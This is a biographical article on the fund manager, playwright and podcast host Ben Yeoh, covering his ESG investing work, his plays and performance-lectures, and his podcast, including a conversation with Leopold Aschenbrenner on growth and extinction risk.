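# Ben Yeoh's work as investor, playwright and podcast host

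## Education and career in healthcare and sustainable investing

Ben (Benjamin) Yeoh is a London fund manager who specialises in healthcare companies. He also writes plays for the stage and BBC Radio and hosts *Ben Yeoh Chats*, a podcast of long interviews. He collects his work from all three careers on the website Then Do Better.

Yeoh began investing and writing plays at the same time. In *About*, a short autobiographical page, he describes "a dual career as a playwright and an investment analyst" for most of his twenties, then a decade of writing less and sitting on the boards of theatre companies. He started the podcast twenty years after his first job in finance.

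| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Starts work in investment; first staged work as a playwright |
| 2008 | Analyst at the bank Dresdner Kleinwort |
| About 2011 | Joins First State Investments, a fund manager |
| 2012 | Wins a StarMine award for picking healthcare stocks |
| 2014 | Joins RBC Global Asset Management |
| 2018 | Publishes an opinion article in the *Financial Times* |
| 2021 | Starts *Ben Yeoh Chats* |
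| 2022 | Argues for US climate disclosure rules |

Outside finance, Yeoh's writing and interviews overlap with several intellectual movements. Progress studies, named in 2019, is the study of why science, technology and living standards advance and how to speed them up. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to find where money or effort does the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. A central concern for many longtermists is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. On a profile page for readers interested in effective altruism, Yeoh mentions giving out microgrants (small personal grants) and sometimes interviewing people close to the movement.

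### Cambridge and Harvard

Yeoh won a scholarship to Westminster School in London and then read Natural Sciences at Emmanuel College, Cambridge, according to *Long-distance call*, a 2008 profile in the South China Morning Post. Chatham House's *Benjamin Yeoh* lists his specialism as experimental psychology and neuroscience. Pensions Age's *Speaker profile* adds that he took the top first in his year, though speakers usually supply such biographies themselves.

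Yeoh went to Harvard on a Herchel Smith scholarship and probably studied both science and theatre there, with theatre taking the larger share. Each biography describes the part that suits its readers. Pensions Age and IPE's *Ben Yeoh*, both written for pension fund audiences, describe postgraduate work in behavioural neuroscience, while a South China Morning Post profile of him as a playwright describes dramaturgy (the study of how plays work on stage) and playwriting. Yeoh told the newspaper he had "also continued to study some science at Harvard". In *Ben Yeoh*, the transcript of a CFA Institute podcast recorded in April 2022, he recalled doing "a lot more in theater making, poetry, and writing" there.

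### From selling research to managing money

Yeoh started working in investment in 2001, according to Then Do Better's *Investor Biography*. His early jobs were on the sell-side, at banks and brokers that supply company research to investors. IPE lists two of these employers, the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and Atlantic Equities, a London broker in American shares. The South China Morning Post reported him working at a third, Dresdner Kleinwort, in 2008. He probably worked at ABN AMRO first, then Dresdner Kleinwort, then Atlantic Equities, but the public biographies give no start or end dates for these jobs.

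According to IPE, Yeoh spent three years at First State Investments before joining RBC Global Asset Management, the fund arm of Royal Bank of Canada. RBC dates his arrival to early 2014, so he moved to the buy-side, the firms that invest clients' money, in about 2011. At RBC he is the global equity team's healthcare specialist and its expert on ESG, the environmental, social and governance factors that investors use in judging a company.

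A sell-side analyst writes reports and talks to fund managers, and does well if they value the service, but does not manage a portfolio. A buy-side manager has to commit money, live with the result and decide how to vote the shares. Their time horizons can also differ. The insurer Aviva (2019) told the European markets regulator in evidence that mainstream sell-side analysts spent only 12 per cent of their time on companies' prospects more than a year ahead. Someone interested in slow-moving matters such as staff relations or drug pricing therefore has a reason to prefer the buy side, although Yeoh does not give this as his motive. As a senior portfolio manager, he was responsible for $27 billion of global equities in March 2021, according to the University of Oxford's *Benjamin Yeoh*.

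### What a healthcare analyst does

An analyst who covers drug companies estimates how much cash each medicine will bring in, how likely it is to pass its trials, when its patent runs out and what governments will pay. The standard way to value the company from these estimates is to discount the cash it is expected to generate. If the company generates cash C₁ next year, C₂ the year after and so on, and investors require a return of r, its value today is C₁/(1+r) + C₂/(1+r)² + …, continued for as long as the cash lasts.

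Early in Yeoh's career, around 2002 and 2003, drug companies had to decide whether to supply HIV medicines to African countries at very low prices. Analysing that decision takes judgement. A hypothetical company might make £1 billion a year in profit from an HIV drug in rich countries and £10 million in Africa. Selling at cost in Africa would lose it £10 million a year, or about 1 per cent of the profit. But if traders shipped the cheap packs back to Europe (parallel importing) and displaced 5 per cent of the sales there, it would lose £50 million a year for the life of the patent. If it refused to supply at low prices, governments might override the patent or bargain harder over the next drug. The African price hardly matters to the valuation, and the analyst's time is better spent on whether the company can prevent parallel importing and how refusal would affect its standing with regulators.

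Yeoh says the real obstacles at the time were parallel importing, patents and pricing, and that he took part in talks among companies, investors and others to overcome them. He says the drugs did reach patients, partly "on the back of beer trucks and soft drinks trucks". He considers this an early success for collaborative engagement, in which investors press companies jointly, and says it led him to look for cases where a company and society both gain. Yeoh is the only source for his own part in the effort. Campaigners, makers of generic drugs and aid programmes were working towards the same goal in those years, so it is hard to tell how much credit the investors deserve.

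### Integrated research and the two awards

Older ethical funds mostly excluded industries such as tobacco and arms, whatever the price. Investors who use "integrated" research consider the whole market and assess whether a social or environmental matter will change a company's cash flows. Yeoh calls the first approach "values" and the second "value". An investor may avoid a company on principle, or may value it lower because its staff leave over bad treatment and are hard to replace.

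In the 2022 podcast, Yeoh said his team first asks which factors are material, meaning important enough to affect a company's long-term prospects. Water supply is material for a drinks maker in Africa but probably irrelevant to a financial services firm. The team then adjusts its forecasts of long-term cash flow. Some investors instead raise the discount rate r for a badly run company, which automatically lowers the present value of every future year's cash flow. Adjusting the forecasts is more demanding, because the analyst has to specify what will go wrong, when, and how much it will cost.

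Yeoh's claim that this can beat the market rests on intangibles such as skills, ideas, reputation and relationships with regulators. He cites the economists Jonathan Haskel and Stian Westlake on how much of the value of modern businesses is intangible. Annual reports describe this value poorly, so a patient analyst may find some that share prices don't fully reflect.

Yeoh's two prizes measure different things. The Thomson Extel rating, which he won at ABN AMRO for integrated research across all sectors, comes from a vote, so a top place shows that clients and peers thought well of the research. Thomson Reuters (2013) described that year's survey as the views of more than 500 investment professionals in 29 countries, with contributions from 215 buy-side firms and 26 brokers and research houses. It was the eleventh annual survey, which puts the first in 2003 and Yeoh's rating in that year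 or soon after. The 2012 StarMine award is closer to a test of results, since StarMine scores analysts on the returns from their buy and sell recommendations against an industry benchmark. Those awards normally go to sell-side analysts, but Yeoh had moved to the buy side at First State in about 2011, so the prize may reward recommendations he made at Atlantic Equities shortly before. A stock-picking award for a single year could also owe a lot to luck.

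### Textbook, committees and the *Financial Times*

When Audioboom's *The 50 Shades Of Green* (2019) introduced Yeoh to podcast listeners in November 2019, he chaired the committee that advises Royal London Asset Management on responsible investment. He also sat on the investor advisory group of the Financial Reporting Council, the UK regulator for audit and corporate reporting, which he has since left. He has also served on an advisory group to the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting rules that most countries outside the United States use. He is an associate fellow of the Sustainability Accelerator at Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, which still lists him as chair of the Royal London committee.

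He had also co-written the textbook for the certificate in ESG investing from CFA UK, a professional society for investment analysts. The CFA Institute later took the certificate worldwide. Yeoh and the investor Jason Mitchell wrote about portfolio management, and Yeoh says they aimed to describe the techniques practitioners had in common without judging whether those techniques improve returns. In a talk to CFA UK, *Integrating ESG into investment process and valuation*, Yeoh (2019) listed varied reasons for investors to care about ESG, only some of which depend on it making money. They included regulation, client demand, reputation, lower risk and higher returns.

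Yeoh wrote his January 2018 *Financial Times* article for fellow fund managers. In the summary in the Then Do Better post *ESG is important, to you too fund manager*, he tells active managers, who choose shares instead of tracking an index, that this is their time to prove their worth, starting with "the right long-term business questions". He adds that some companies already answer such questions and wonders whether investors are listening. He was blunter with Benefits Canada, saying that many fund managers "have failed in their stewardship responsibilities", meaning their duties as shareholders, chiefly voting and talking to management.

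### Two essays on value and quality

In *Why is a stock price like a piece of art?*, Yeoh (2022) took his interest in intangibles much further. He argues that a share price sums up everything people think about a company's assets, debts, reputation and future cash at one moment, and that it exists only because people believe in it. Art works the same way. Nobody values Marcel Duchamp's 1917 urinal for its porcelain, just as the price of a medicine has little to do with the cost of its chemicals. Yeoh once paid about £100 for a handmade bucket in Kyoto, while buckets by a maker known as an artist sell for thousands.

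The comparison between shares and paintings works well for intangibles but less well for prices. A share is a claim on profits, so the owner of a sound company can collect dividends for decades even if no one else admires it, while a painting pays nothing until someone buys it. Yeoh's method of valuing companies by their long-term cash flows depends on this difference.

The other essay is the closest to original research among his investment writing. In Then Do Better's *Quality of Government matters more than size of government*, Yeoh extended work by the economist Ed Dolan, who had compared countries on prosperity and freedom. Dolan's quality score measures the rule of law, fair criminal justice and freedom from corruption, according to the Niskanen Center's *That government is best which governs well, not least*. Yeoh entered figures by hand for peace, human development, education and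 life expectancy, and calculated simple correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

| Measure | Correlation with quality of government | Correlation with size score |
|---|---|---|
| Peace index (lower = more peaceful) | −0.71 | 0.32 |
| Human Development Index | 0.75 | −0.53 |

The size score is higher for smaller governments, so the correlation of −0.53 means that countries with larger governments tend to be more developed. Quality has the stronger link both times, accounting for about 57 per cent of the variation in human development, against 28 per cent for size. Among richer countries, the size effect nearly vanishes. Yeoh took this as tentative support for "state capacity", the idea that a government's competence matters more than its scope, and picked out Singapore, South Korea, Ireland and Switzerland as small governments worth studying.

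He calls the exercise a "late night pet-project" and is open about its limits. Rich countries tend to have better governments (Dolan found a correlation of 0.74 between government quality and the logarithm of income per head), so wealth may explain much of the pattern. Dolan's regressions found that quality still predicted freedom after accounting for income, but freedom is not one of Yeoh's measures. Education and life expectancy are also components of the Human Development Index, so Yeoh's four tests are closer to two independent ones.

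### Does ESG investing work?

Critics of ESG say that it does not earn better returns and that it changes little in the world. The *Financial Times* journalist Robert Armstrong made both criticisms in an August 2020 article, which iono.fm summarises and disputes, and he called ESG's conceptual foundations weak. In an undated investor survey by RBC Global Asset Management, Yeoh's employer, only 5 per cent of American respondents firmly expected ESG investments to do better than others, while 26 per cent expected them to do worse.

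Performance figures offer limited evidence for either side of the debate over ESG investing. FGA (2023), an American advocacy group that opposed climate disclosure rules, pointed out that the ten largest ESG funds all made double-digit losses in 2022 and that eight of them did worse than the S&P 500 index of large American companies. But the index itself fell by nearly a fifth that year, and oil companies, which many ESG funds avoid, did very well. Relative returns in a single year like that mostly reflect how oil performed.

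Yeoh thinks "does ESG work?" is the wrong question, because the label covers too many different things. Nobody would ask whether value investing works without asking which sort. He prefers narrower claims, such as the finding by Alex Edmans, a finance professor at London Business School, that companies with happy and engaged employees tend to produce better returns. Yeoh's point about method is fair, but if only particular techniques can succeed or fail, nobody can sell "ESG" as such on the promise of higher returns. Edmans has drawn much the same conclusion, calling ESG "both extremely important and nothing special", a line the columnist Somerset Webb (2023) quotes with approval.

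Yeoh is more willing than many in the business to concede that investing has a limited real-world effect. Most share trading moves money between investors, not to the company, so he sees engagement and voting as one of the main ways a shareholder makes a difference. Benefits Canada cites a 2016 study in which Elroy Dimson and colleagues found that engagement can add value. Engagement cannot add value unless investors know what to ask about, which is why Yeoh began advocating for disclosure.

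### The US climate disclosure rules

On 21 March 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed that listed companies report their climate risks and greenhouse gas emissions. Yeoh published *Why Consider Supporting SEC Climate Disclosures* on 10 April and urged readers to send in comments. He drew part of his case from the financial columnist Matt Levine, who describes the SEC as a regulator of everything because American companies touch every part of life and must tell investors what matters. Yeoh gave that idea a weight of about 40 per cent and estimated a 72 per cent chance that the rules would improve innovation and risk management, but he offered no calculation for either number.

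In the podcast later that month, Yeoh began with the objections of Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, who had argued that companies must already disclose anything material and that the SEC is not an environmental regulator. Yeoh had some sympathy with the first point but said that in practice companies leave gaps. He also argued that climate risk might be trivial for one small company but still matter across the 2,000 largest. Many funds own all 2,000, he said, and their investors need figures from every company to judge the risk to the whole portfolio. He warned against expecting too much from the data, since investors can learn little about where a company is heading from a carbon figure alone.

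The SEC adopted a reduced version on 6 March 2024 by three votes to two. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to scrap climate disclosure rules for public companies* notes that the SEC had dropped the proposal to make companies report emissions from their supply chains and the use of their products. Opponents sued, and the SEC suspended the rules that April while the courts considered them. In March 2025, under new leadership, it stopped defending them. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), published in June, proposes to withdraw them completely.

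In that document, the SEC rejects almost every point of Yeoh's second answer. It now holds that materiality must be judged company by company, and that it should not require information on the grounds that it is "useful for any one investment strategy". It expects investors who want more information to ask for it and companies to volunteer it. In Yeoh's experience, companies often do not. Chemnick (2026) reports in *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* that public pension managers told the SEC something similar in August. Comments closed on 3 August 2026 with the rules still suspended, and the rules have never taken effect.

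Investors can still ask companies directly, but the SEC may make that harder too. In October, Attanayake (2026) reported in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* on a planned change to the rules for shareholder proposals, the resolutions that investors put to a vote at annual meetings. These are not binding, but managers can feel pressure to take them seriously.

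## Plays, radio drama and performance-lectures

Yeoh came to playwriting through directing. He told the South China Morning Post in 2008 that he had mostly directed at Cambridge, so studying theatre at Harvard "was not a big step". He remembered "no epiphany as such", but he had always written and had enjoyed directing, "so why not write for theatre?" His teachers at Harvard included the playwright Adrienne Kennedy, the poet Forrest Gander and the dramaturg Gideon Lester, according to Then Do Better's *Writer & Theatre Biography*.

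Yeoh was among the first generation of writers on the Soho Theatre's Young Writers' Programme in London, according to Wikipedia's *Benjamin Yeoh*. In 2005 he joined the writers' programme at the Royal Court, a theatre best known for new plays.

By 2008 he was an analyst at Dresdner Kleinwort and had written four plays. When the newspaper asked how the two jobs fitted together, Yeoh said that both are fairly solitary, both need lateral thinking, and they "do not interfere with one another". If pushed, he would call himself "a playwright first", though he distrusted such labels. The jobs are more likely to interfere during rehearsals, when a director may want the writer in the room during office hours, than during drafting, which a writer can do at night.

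Ten years later he was more struck by how little theatre and investing knew of each other. In *Cutting silos* (2018), Yeoh calls himself "a playwright and a pension fund asset manager" and admits he can't interest his theatre friends in pensions. He had just spoken at an event on British East Asian theatre. Few people from mainstream theatre attended, which reminded him of mainstream investors' attitude to ESG.

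### Three early plays

Elizabeth Freestone directed *Lemon Love*, which ran at the Finborough, a small theatre in west London, from 10 to 28 April 2001. UK Theatre Web describes a young couple "trying to fall in love against their better judgement". An older, mystical couple guides and scolds them. Wikipedia calls the play a revenge love story and cites a piece for the plot titled "A fruitless experience", a headline that suggests a negative review.

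The more ambitious *Lost in Peru* ran at Camden People's Theatre in April 2003 with Arts Council funding. It took the form of a conference on torture victims. One man laments the end of a relationship while another recounts his captivity. Yeoh drew on real cases from Turkey to Tibet and on Latin America's "disappeared", people whom governments secretly abducted and usually killed. UK Theatre Web's *Lost in Peru* preserves the play's publicity, which raises the question of whether "private grief" can be "measured on the same scale as public pain". A conference suits that question because delegates formally discuss other people's suffering while having troubles of their own.

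In a review quoted on Wikipedia, Lyn Gardner of the *Guardian* credited Yeoh and the director, Sarah Levinsky, with trying to push the boundaries of form. But she thought both needed reminding that there is no point in innovations whose "tricksiness" might "bore the audience to death". She objected to the staging, and Yeoh's later work was not noticeably more conventional.

*Yellow Gentlemen* took longer to reach the stage. Yellow Earth, a British East Asian company, produced a reading at the Soho Theatre in 2004 under the title *Yellow Men*, and a full production followed at Oval House in south London in February and March 2006. In the play, Tommy Lee, who came to Britain in the 1950s, is dying and waiting for his daughter so he can tell her something. Two men stand between him and death, and what he knows could change their lives.

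The cast list on UK Theatre Web names three actors, playing Tommy Lee young, middle-aged and old. The dying man is evidently arguing with his earlier selves, who still have time to live differently. The time warp has a dramatic purpose because the play explores what would happen if a life "could be undone", and the younger men have a stake in the answer. The *Time Out* reviewer found "a vertiginous sense of possibility and regret" in an "intelligent script".

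### *Nakamitsu*

Yeoh's best-received play is a version of a medieval Japanese Noh play. The Embassy of Japan in the UK's *What's New* describes Noh as a classical form, about seven centuries old, that combines dance, drama, poetry and music with elaborate costumes and masks. It is slow and highly formal. In *NAKAMITSU. To 16 June*, Ramsden recalls the journalist Bernard Levin falling asleep at a performance and waking to find that the actors had not moved.

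The original script, traditionally but doubtfully attributed to the Noh master Zeami, is only a dozen pages long. Nakamitsu serves Lord Mitsunaka, whose son Bijiyo has neglected his studies at a mountain monastery. When the boy comes home unable to read, his father orders Nakamitsu to behead him. Nakamitsu's own son, Kochiyo, offers to die in Bijiyo's place. Bijiyo is willing to die too, so Nakamitsu has to choose between his child and his duty. In the traditional play he kills Kochiyo and lets his lord believe that Bijiyo is dead. An abbot later brings Bijiyo home, and Nakamitsu has to dance at the celebration.

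The Arcades Project's *Nakamitsu at the Gate Theatre* (2007) quotes Yeoh as saying that he wanted only "to hint towards the original" rather than reproduce Noh. He pointed out that a Noh actor trains for 20 or 30 years, like a ballet dancer, and said it "would be a mistake" to have western actors copy a living tradition.

His main change was to put a modern story around the old one. The audience enters a strip club, where a dancer in school uniform performs for businessmen. A man arrives with a gun, and a customer and the dancer compete to be shot. When he fires, the actors change into traditional costume and act out the story of Nakamitsu as a parable. The production returns to the gunman at the end. The modern story sets up the medieval dilemma, since in both stories two people offer to die and one man must choose between them.

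Yeoh also swapped the languages, so the western actors speak Japanese in the modern scene, dressed in suits and club clothes, and the medieval story is in English. The Arcades Project thought this the cleverest thing in the play, because English comes as a relief just as everything on stage begins to look Japanese. The swap also makes it clear that an English-speaking audience only ever gets a substitute for the original, which translations usually hide.

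The script won the 2006 translation award from the Gate Theatre and the drama publisher Oberon Books. The Gate, a tiny theatre in Notting Hill, staged it from 24 May to 16 June 2007. Jonathan Munby directed, and found physical images for a very spare text. Bijiyo stands on a bright cloth and fails to read the writing supposedly on it, then his father ties him up in it and drags him about. Ansuman Biswas played live percussion, which Ramsden heard as related to the club's disco music. The evening lasted 55 minutes.

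Gardner also reviewed this play, four years after *Lost in Peru*, and called it "small but exquisitely formed". She described it as fusion theatre, "both strange and familiar". *The Times* said its "richness gives it stature". Yeoh was again experimenting with form, but this time a strong, simple plot held the play together, which may be why Gardner reacted so differently.

Bloggers also liked the play. *Noh Doubt* (Interval Drinks, 2007) reviews a preview, for which the blogger's only preparation was a hasty look at Wikipedia. It describes the dancer and his banana as bewildering, but the story as easy to follow and "gripping". The Arcades Project's praise should carry slightly less weight, because the reviewer may have been friendly with Yeoh. The reviewer calls him "Ben", and Yeoh ran a popular theatre blog at the time.

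### Writing for radio

Yeoh's first piece on the BBC was a story about the invention of fireworks, which the actor David Yip read on Radio 3 in 2004. Two radio plays followed within three months of each other, in the winter before *Nakamitsu* opened. In a 2007 article for the London Theatre Blog, *Ben Yeoh on Writing for Radio*, he explained how a writer gets radio work.

He advised beginners to aim for Radio 4's 45-minute afternoon play, because the station made more of these than of any other kind of drama and its controller was more willing to take risks on them. The slot came straight after *The Archers*, a serial about a farming village, so plays about farms were unlikely to be accepted. He suggested that writers listen to a lot of radio, find a producer whose work they like, and send her an idea of two or three lines. If she likes it, she may expand it into a paragraph and show it to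 the controller. Yeoh suspected that most ideas failed at this stage, often for reasons unrelated to quality, such as two war plays already in the schedule. A full pitch then went to the BBC, where essentially one person decided, and the answer took about six months. He therefore suggested waiting to write the script until somebody had bought the idea.

*Patent Breaking Life Saving*, a comic radio play, aired on the BBC World Service in December 2006. In it, an African president starts giving out medicines for free only after he hits his head. Yeoh wrote the play while he was a pharmaceuticals analyst, a few years after the talks on HIV drugs for Africa, and based the plot on the industry's worry about governments overriding patents. His biography quotes no review of it.

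The second play, *The Places in Between*, aired in Radio 4's afternoon slot on 15 February 2007. Yeoh adapted it from a book by Rory Stewart, later a Member of Parliament, about walking across Afghanistan in early 2002, just after the fall of the Taliban. Stewart set out from Herat for Kabul with two armed guards whom the local governor had insisted on. He made most of the journey with only a dog called Babur for company, according to Then Do Better's *Places in Between*. Such a solitary journey is awkward to adapt for radio because a character with nobody to talk to can easily turn into a narrator.

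The *Guardian* called it "a superb dramatisation" and, like *The Times*, made it the radio pick of the day. Newspapers print these picks on the morning of the broadcast, so they are recommendations to listeners rather than full reviews. Yeoh's website lists Steven Canny as the director, but Wikipedia, citing a BBC programme page, lists Kirsty Williams.

### *Thinking Bigly* and the performance-lecture

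Yeoh stayed off the stage for most of his career. In *Me and the Young Vic space* (2018), he called himself "firmly a not-on-stage-person" and said his only London appearance had been a tiny part in a reading fifteen years earlier, but within about a year he was performing his own show.

Yeoh was looking for a way to present his arguments about sustainability and chose the performance-lecture, in which the performer gives a talk as themselves. Artists developed the form in the 1960s, though Yeoh traces it back to the composer John Cage's *Lecture on Nothing* of about 1950. In Then Do Better's *What's a performance lecture?*, he calls it "almost an anti-Ted Talk". He thinks a TED speaker presents an idea and vouches for it, while a performance-lecture offers "a part-idea that you have to complete" and leaves the audience to judge whether it is true.

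Yeoh wrote *Thinking Bigly: A Guide to Saving the World* with David Finnigan, an Australian theatre-maker who works with research scientists on plays about climate. They perform it together when Finnigan is in London, and otherwise Yeoh does it alone. The audience shapes the evening in several ways:

- People make "climate change confessions", and say what they hope for.
- They choose what to discuss from a stall of topics, since there isn't time for all of them.
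- The performers stop for "believability" checks, in which the audience considers how far it trusts what it has just heard.
- The audience works through second-order effects, the consequences of consequences. A more efficient car burns less fuel per mile, for instance, but it is also cheaper to run, so its owner may drive further.

The tone is hopeful. Yeoh and Finnigan concede that companies and governments bear most of the responsibility, and that many green choices look worse on closer inspection. They then give examples of cultures that changed within a few years, to suggest that habits that seem fixed may change too.

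Yeoh had announced a public performance in London for 26 March 2020, but the pandemic closed British theatres ten days before it. Kressly reviewed a streamed version in *Review, Thinking Bigly online*. Slides filled two thirds of the screen, and a live chat ran down the side. She found it "engaging, informative and interactive" and liked being able to talk to other spectators without disturbing anyone, but she thought it leaned "more towards a lecture than a performance", at least online. Although the show is an anti-TED talk, she took the success of TED videos as a sign that the form suits the screen.

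The venues suggest the same tension. Yeoh performed the show at theatres and the Museum of London, but also at the accountants PwC, the insurance broker Aon, CFA UK and his own employer, RBC. In *Power of Silence, Performing Thinking Bigly* (2020), he describes standing before 200 people at a university, about to ask its senior managers to commit to a sustainability plan. He paused between slides for longer than he intended and felt the whole room waiting. He had used such silences as a writer and director, but found holding one himself "slightly daunting". The pause was probably good theatre, but in asking for a commitment Yeoh was offering more than a part-idea.

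### The funeral show and *Mirror Man*

The second show, *Thinking Bigly: How We Die*, fits the form better, because Yeoh needs the audience's help and doesn't know what it will decide. He asks people to plan his funeral and sort out his "death admin", though Camden People's Theatre's *Thinking Bigly* states that "Ben doesn't die in the show". They help compile a playlist for the service and choose what to talk about, including how death has changed over time and how it differs between countries. The hour-long show also includes paper birds and a round of lemon jousting, a game in which players balance a lemon on a spoon and try to knock off their opponent's.

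Wikipedia dates the performances to 2021–25 and is the only source for any as late as 2025. In Then Do Better's *There are two Thinking Bigly shows. One about climate. One about death*, Yeoh announced a first showing of the unfinished piece at Theatre Deli in London on Friday 26 November, which must be 2021. The Camden listing is for a single night, Friday 11 March, which fits 2022. Those two dates are fairly secure.

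*Mirror Man*, Yeoh's current show, which he performs himself, is still a work in progress. It starts from the novelist Ruth Ozeki's experiment of sitting in front of a mirror for an hour. According to Then Do Better's *Mirror Man*, Yeoh moves from a scar by his eye to a childhood story, from a family nose to inheritance, and from the mites that live in eyelashes to how little people know about their own faces. Audience members imagine and draw faces, and at the end look again at their own. Yeoh's *Yellow Gentlemen*, performed by three actors, also showed a man of Chinese descent looking hard at himself.

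### Theatre boards and a decade of less writing

Yeoh worked in theatre mainly as a board member between his plays and his performance-lectures. He spent eight years on the board of Talawa, a leading Black British company, and was its chair by the time he left in 2012. He later chaired Coney, which makes interactive theatre, and he now sits on the board of Improbable, a company known for improvisation.

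A chair mostly handles money, appointments and oversight, which suits someone whose job is to judge company managements. Coney also influenced Yeoh's creative work. He wrote recorded dialogue for its *House of Cards*, an interactive version of the state apartments at Kensington Palace that ran from 2012 to 2014. Finnigan is a Coney associate, and Yeoh thanks the company in the credits for *Thinking Bigly*.

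Yeoh says he "wrote less professionally" in his thirties, which began in December 2008, but gives no reason. He moved to the buy side in those years and took on larger responsibilities, so the two careers may have competed for time more than he had expected. The slowdown had arguably started by November 2008, when he told the newspaper that he was a playwright first. *Nakamitsu*, still the most recent full-length play in his biography, had closed seventeen months earlier.

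## How Ben Yeoh Chats began and what it covers

Yeoh released the first episode of his podcast, *Ben Yeoh Chats*, on 11 April 2021, while English theatres were still closed. His guest was Rebecca Giggs, who wrote *Fathoms*, a book about whales and what people have done to them. His early episode notes list the birdwatcher Mya-Rose Craig as a guest four days later and the poet Rishi Dastidar at the end of the month.

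Yeoh does not seem to have explained publicly why he started the podcast. He may have wanted an audience while theatres were closed. The closest thing to a founding statement is a 57-second trailer from 1 July, when he had already released nine episodes. It describes a show for people "curious about the world".

Some of the first year's guests had ties to Yeoh's other work. Tassos Stevens runs Coney and Lee Simpson is a founder member of Improbable, two of the theatre companies Yeoh has helped to govern. Jason Mitchell was his co-author on the ESG textbook.

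### Format and reach

Yeoh was already blogging about investing and theatre on Then Do Better when he started the podcast. He posts transcripts of most conversations there, with notes and timings, and files each one under Arts or Investing. Those headings suit his two older careers better than the podcast. A conversation about policing, for example, is filed under Arts. He now uses software to help produce the transcripts and warns readers to expect mistakes.

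Each episode has one guest and usually lasts more than an hour. The first three lasted 35 to 49 minutes, but only one of the next 24 was shorter than an hour. Towards the end, Yeoh reads out a few topics and the guest calls each one overrated or underrated, a game Yeoh associates with the economist and podcaster Tyler Cowen. Giggs had to rate cicadas, snails, worms and plankton. Yeoh often joins in, so this round is a good place to look for his own opinions. He then asks about the guest's current projects and finishes by asking for advice.

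Pod Engine counts 93 entries in the *Ben Yeoh Chats* feed up to 18 October 2026, one of which is presumably the trailer. Yeoh released 23 episodes between April and November 2021 but now releases about one a month.

Nobody has published a listener figure for *Ben Yeoh Chats*. According to Yeoh's own page for the show, Listen Notes, a podcast search engine, ranks it in the top 2.5 per cent worldwide. The ranking is relative to other podcasts, many of them abandoned, and the top 2.5 per cent of a directory of three million shows would include 75,000. Pod Engine found 28 ratings on Spotify and the American Apple store, and the British Apple listing has 11 more. Most listeners never leave a rating, so these numbers cannot measure the audience, but they don't suggest a large one.

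### What the episodes are about

A rough count of 57 episodes suggests that the podcast is not mainly about progress studies or effective altruism, despite Yeoh's links with both. The count covers episodes from the start to February 2022 and, using Yeoh's later episode notes in *Ben Yeoh Chats*, from February 2023 to August 2025. Each episode counts once, under the main subject in its title, and the guest's occupation settles doubtful cases.

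| Subject | 2021–22 | 2023–25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts, writing and architecture | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| History, politics, crime, religion and other social subjects | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Climate and nature | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Philosophy and the mind | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Progress and innovation | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Disability, health and illness | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Effective altruism, existential risk and philanthropy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
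| Business and investing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Food | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Education and sport | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Progress and effective altruism together account for nine episodes, or 16 per cent. Counting every title that mentions progress, innovation, philanthropy or effective altruism raises the total to twelve. The arts account for slightly more, at least in the early period, when many guests were theatre people and comedians. Later Yeoh interviewed more historians, reporters and philosophers, and no one mainly about investing.

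The count leaves out about 35 episodes, which could shift the balance somewhat. They include interviews with the philosopher Larry Temkin, with Michael Nielsen on how science makes decisions, and with Deena Mousa on effective philanthropy. But they also include interviews with a retired police officer on the Hillsborough football disaster and, according to the podcast's Podbean listing, with Yeoh's old friend Salima Saxton on having cancer.

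Single episodes can be just as mixed. The writer Dan Wang talked about China, opera, Shakespeare and why London struggles to build things. The data scientist Hannah Ritchie has discussed two books in which she argues that environmental problems are serious and that people are making progress on them. A 2023 "unconference" on progress, where participants set the agenda on the day, also reflects Yeoh's interest in the subject. He has recommended the format to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

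### Leopold Aschenbrenner on growth and extinction

Yeoh released his conversation with Leopold Aschenbrenner on 23 June 2021. Aschenbrenner, who had started at Columbia University at 15, had just graduated at the top of his class. Cowen had liked a draft paper of his, invited him the same day to a conference in Washington, and given him a grant when he arrived. The grant is probably why the transcript appears among the posts on grants on Yeoh's blog.

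The paper is about whether economic growth makes human extinction more or less likely. In Yeoh's *Leopold Aschenbrenner in conversation with Ben Yeoh*, Aschenbrenner explains that new technologies create new dangers, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, but that as people get richer, they care more about staying alive and spend more on safety. In his model, the risk therefore rises for a time and then falls towards zero.

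This holds only if the world is moderately fragile. If it were very robust, the risk would never have risen, which doesn't fit a century in which people invented nuclear weapons. If it were very fragile, someone would eventually destroy everything, however much people spent on safety. Aschenbrenner thought a very fragile world quite possible but argued for acting as if ours isn't one, because a doomed world has little future to protect. Nearly all the expected value (value weighted by probability) therefore lies in worlds where humanity can survive.

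Yeoh then asked whether the time frame matters. Cowen had suggested that civilisation might last between 700 and a few thousand years. Yeoh pointed out that even 1 per cent growth compounds enormously over a million years, which might seem to make the growth rate all-important.

Aschenbrenner drew nearly the opposite conclusion. If the economy grows at 1 per cent instead of 2 per cent for a century, it ends up about 50 years behind. This is a real loss, but extinction would eliminate every later year. Suppose civilisation could last T years, each worth the same, and slower growth loses the equivalent of D years. The delay is worth accepting if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than D/T. For a delay of 50 years, that is about 7 percentage points if civilisation has 700 years left, but only 0.005 of a point if it has a million.

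Yeoh's compounding cannot continue for a million years in any case. An economy growing at 1 per cent a year would be about 10⁴³ times larger after 10,000 years. If growth must eventually reach a physical limit, a slower rate mostly delays that.

The short horizon is also a problem for Cowen's support of faster growth. He arrives at 700 years because he fears that better technology will make nuclear weapons cheap enough for a lunatic to buy. Aschenbrenner said that, in that case, slower growth might extend the 700 years to 1,500.

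He acknowledged two objections to his own paper. The main danger might be a single transition, such as the arrival of powerful AI, which a slower and wiser society would handle better, and politics might fail to keep up with a faster economy. He still leaned towards growth, partly because vaccines had done more than social distancing to beat Covid, but called the matter "a very, very open question".

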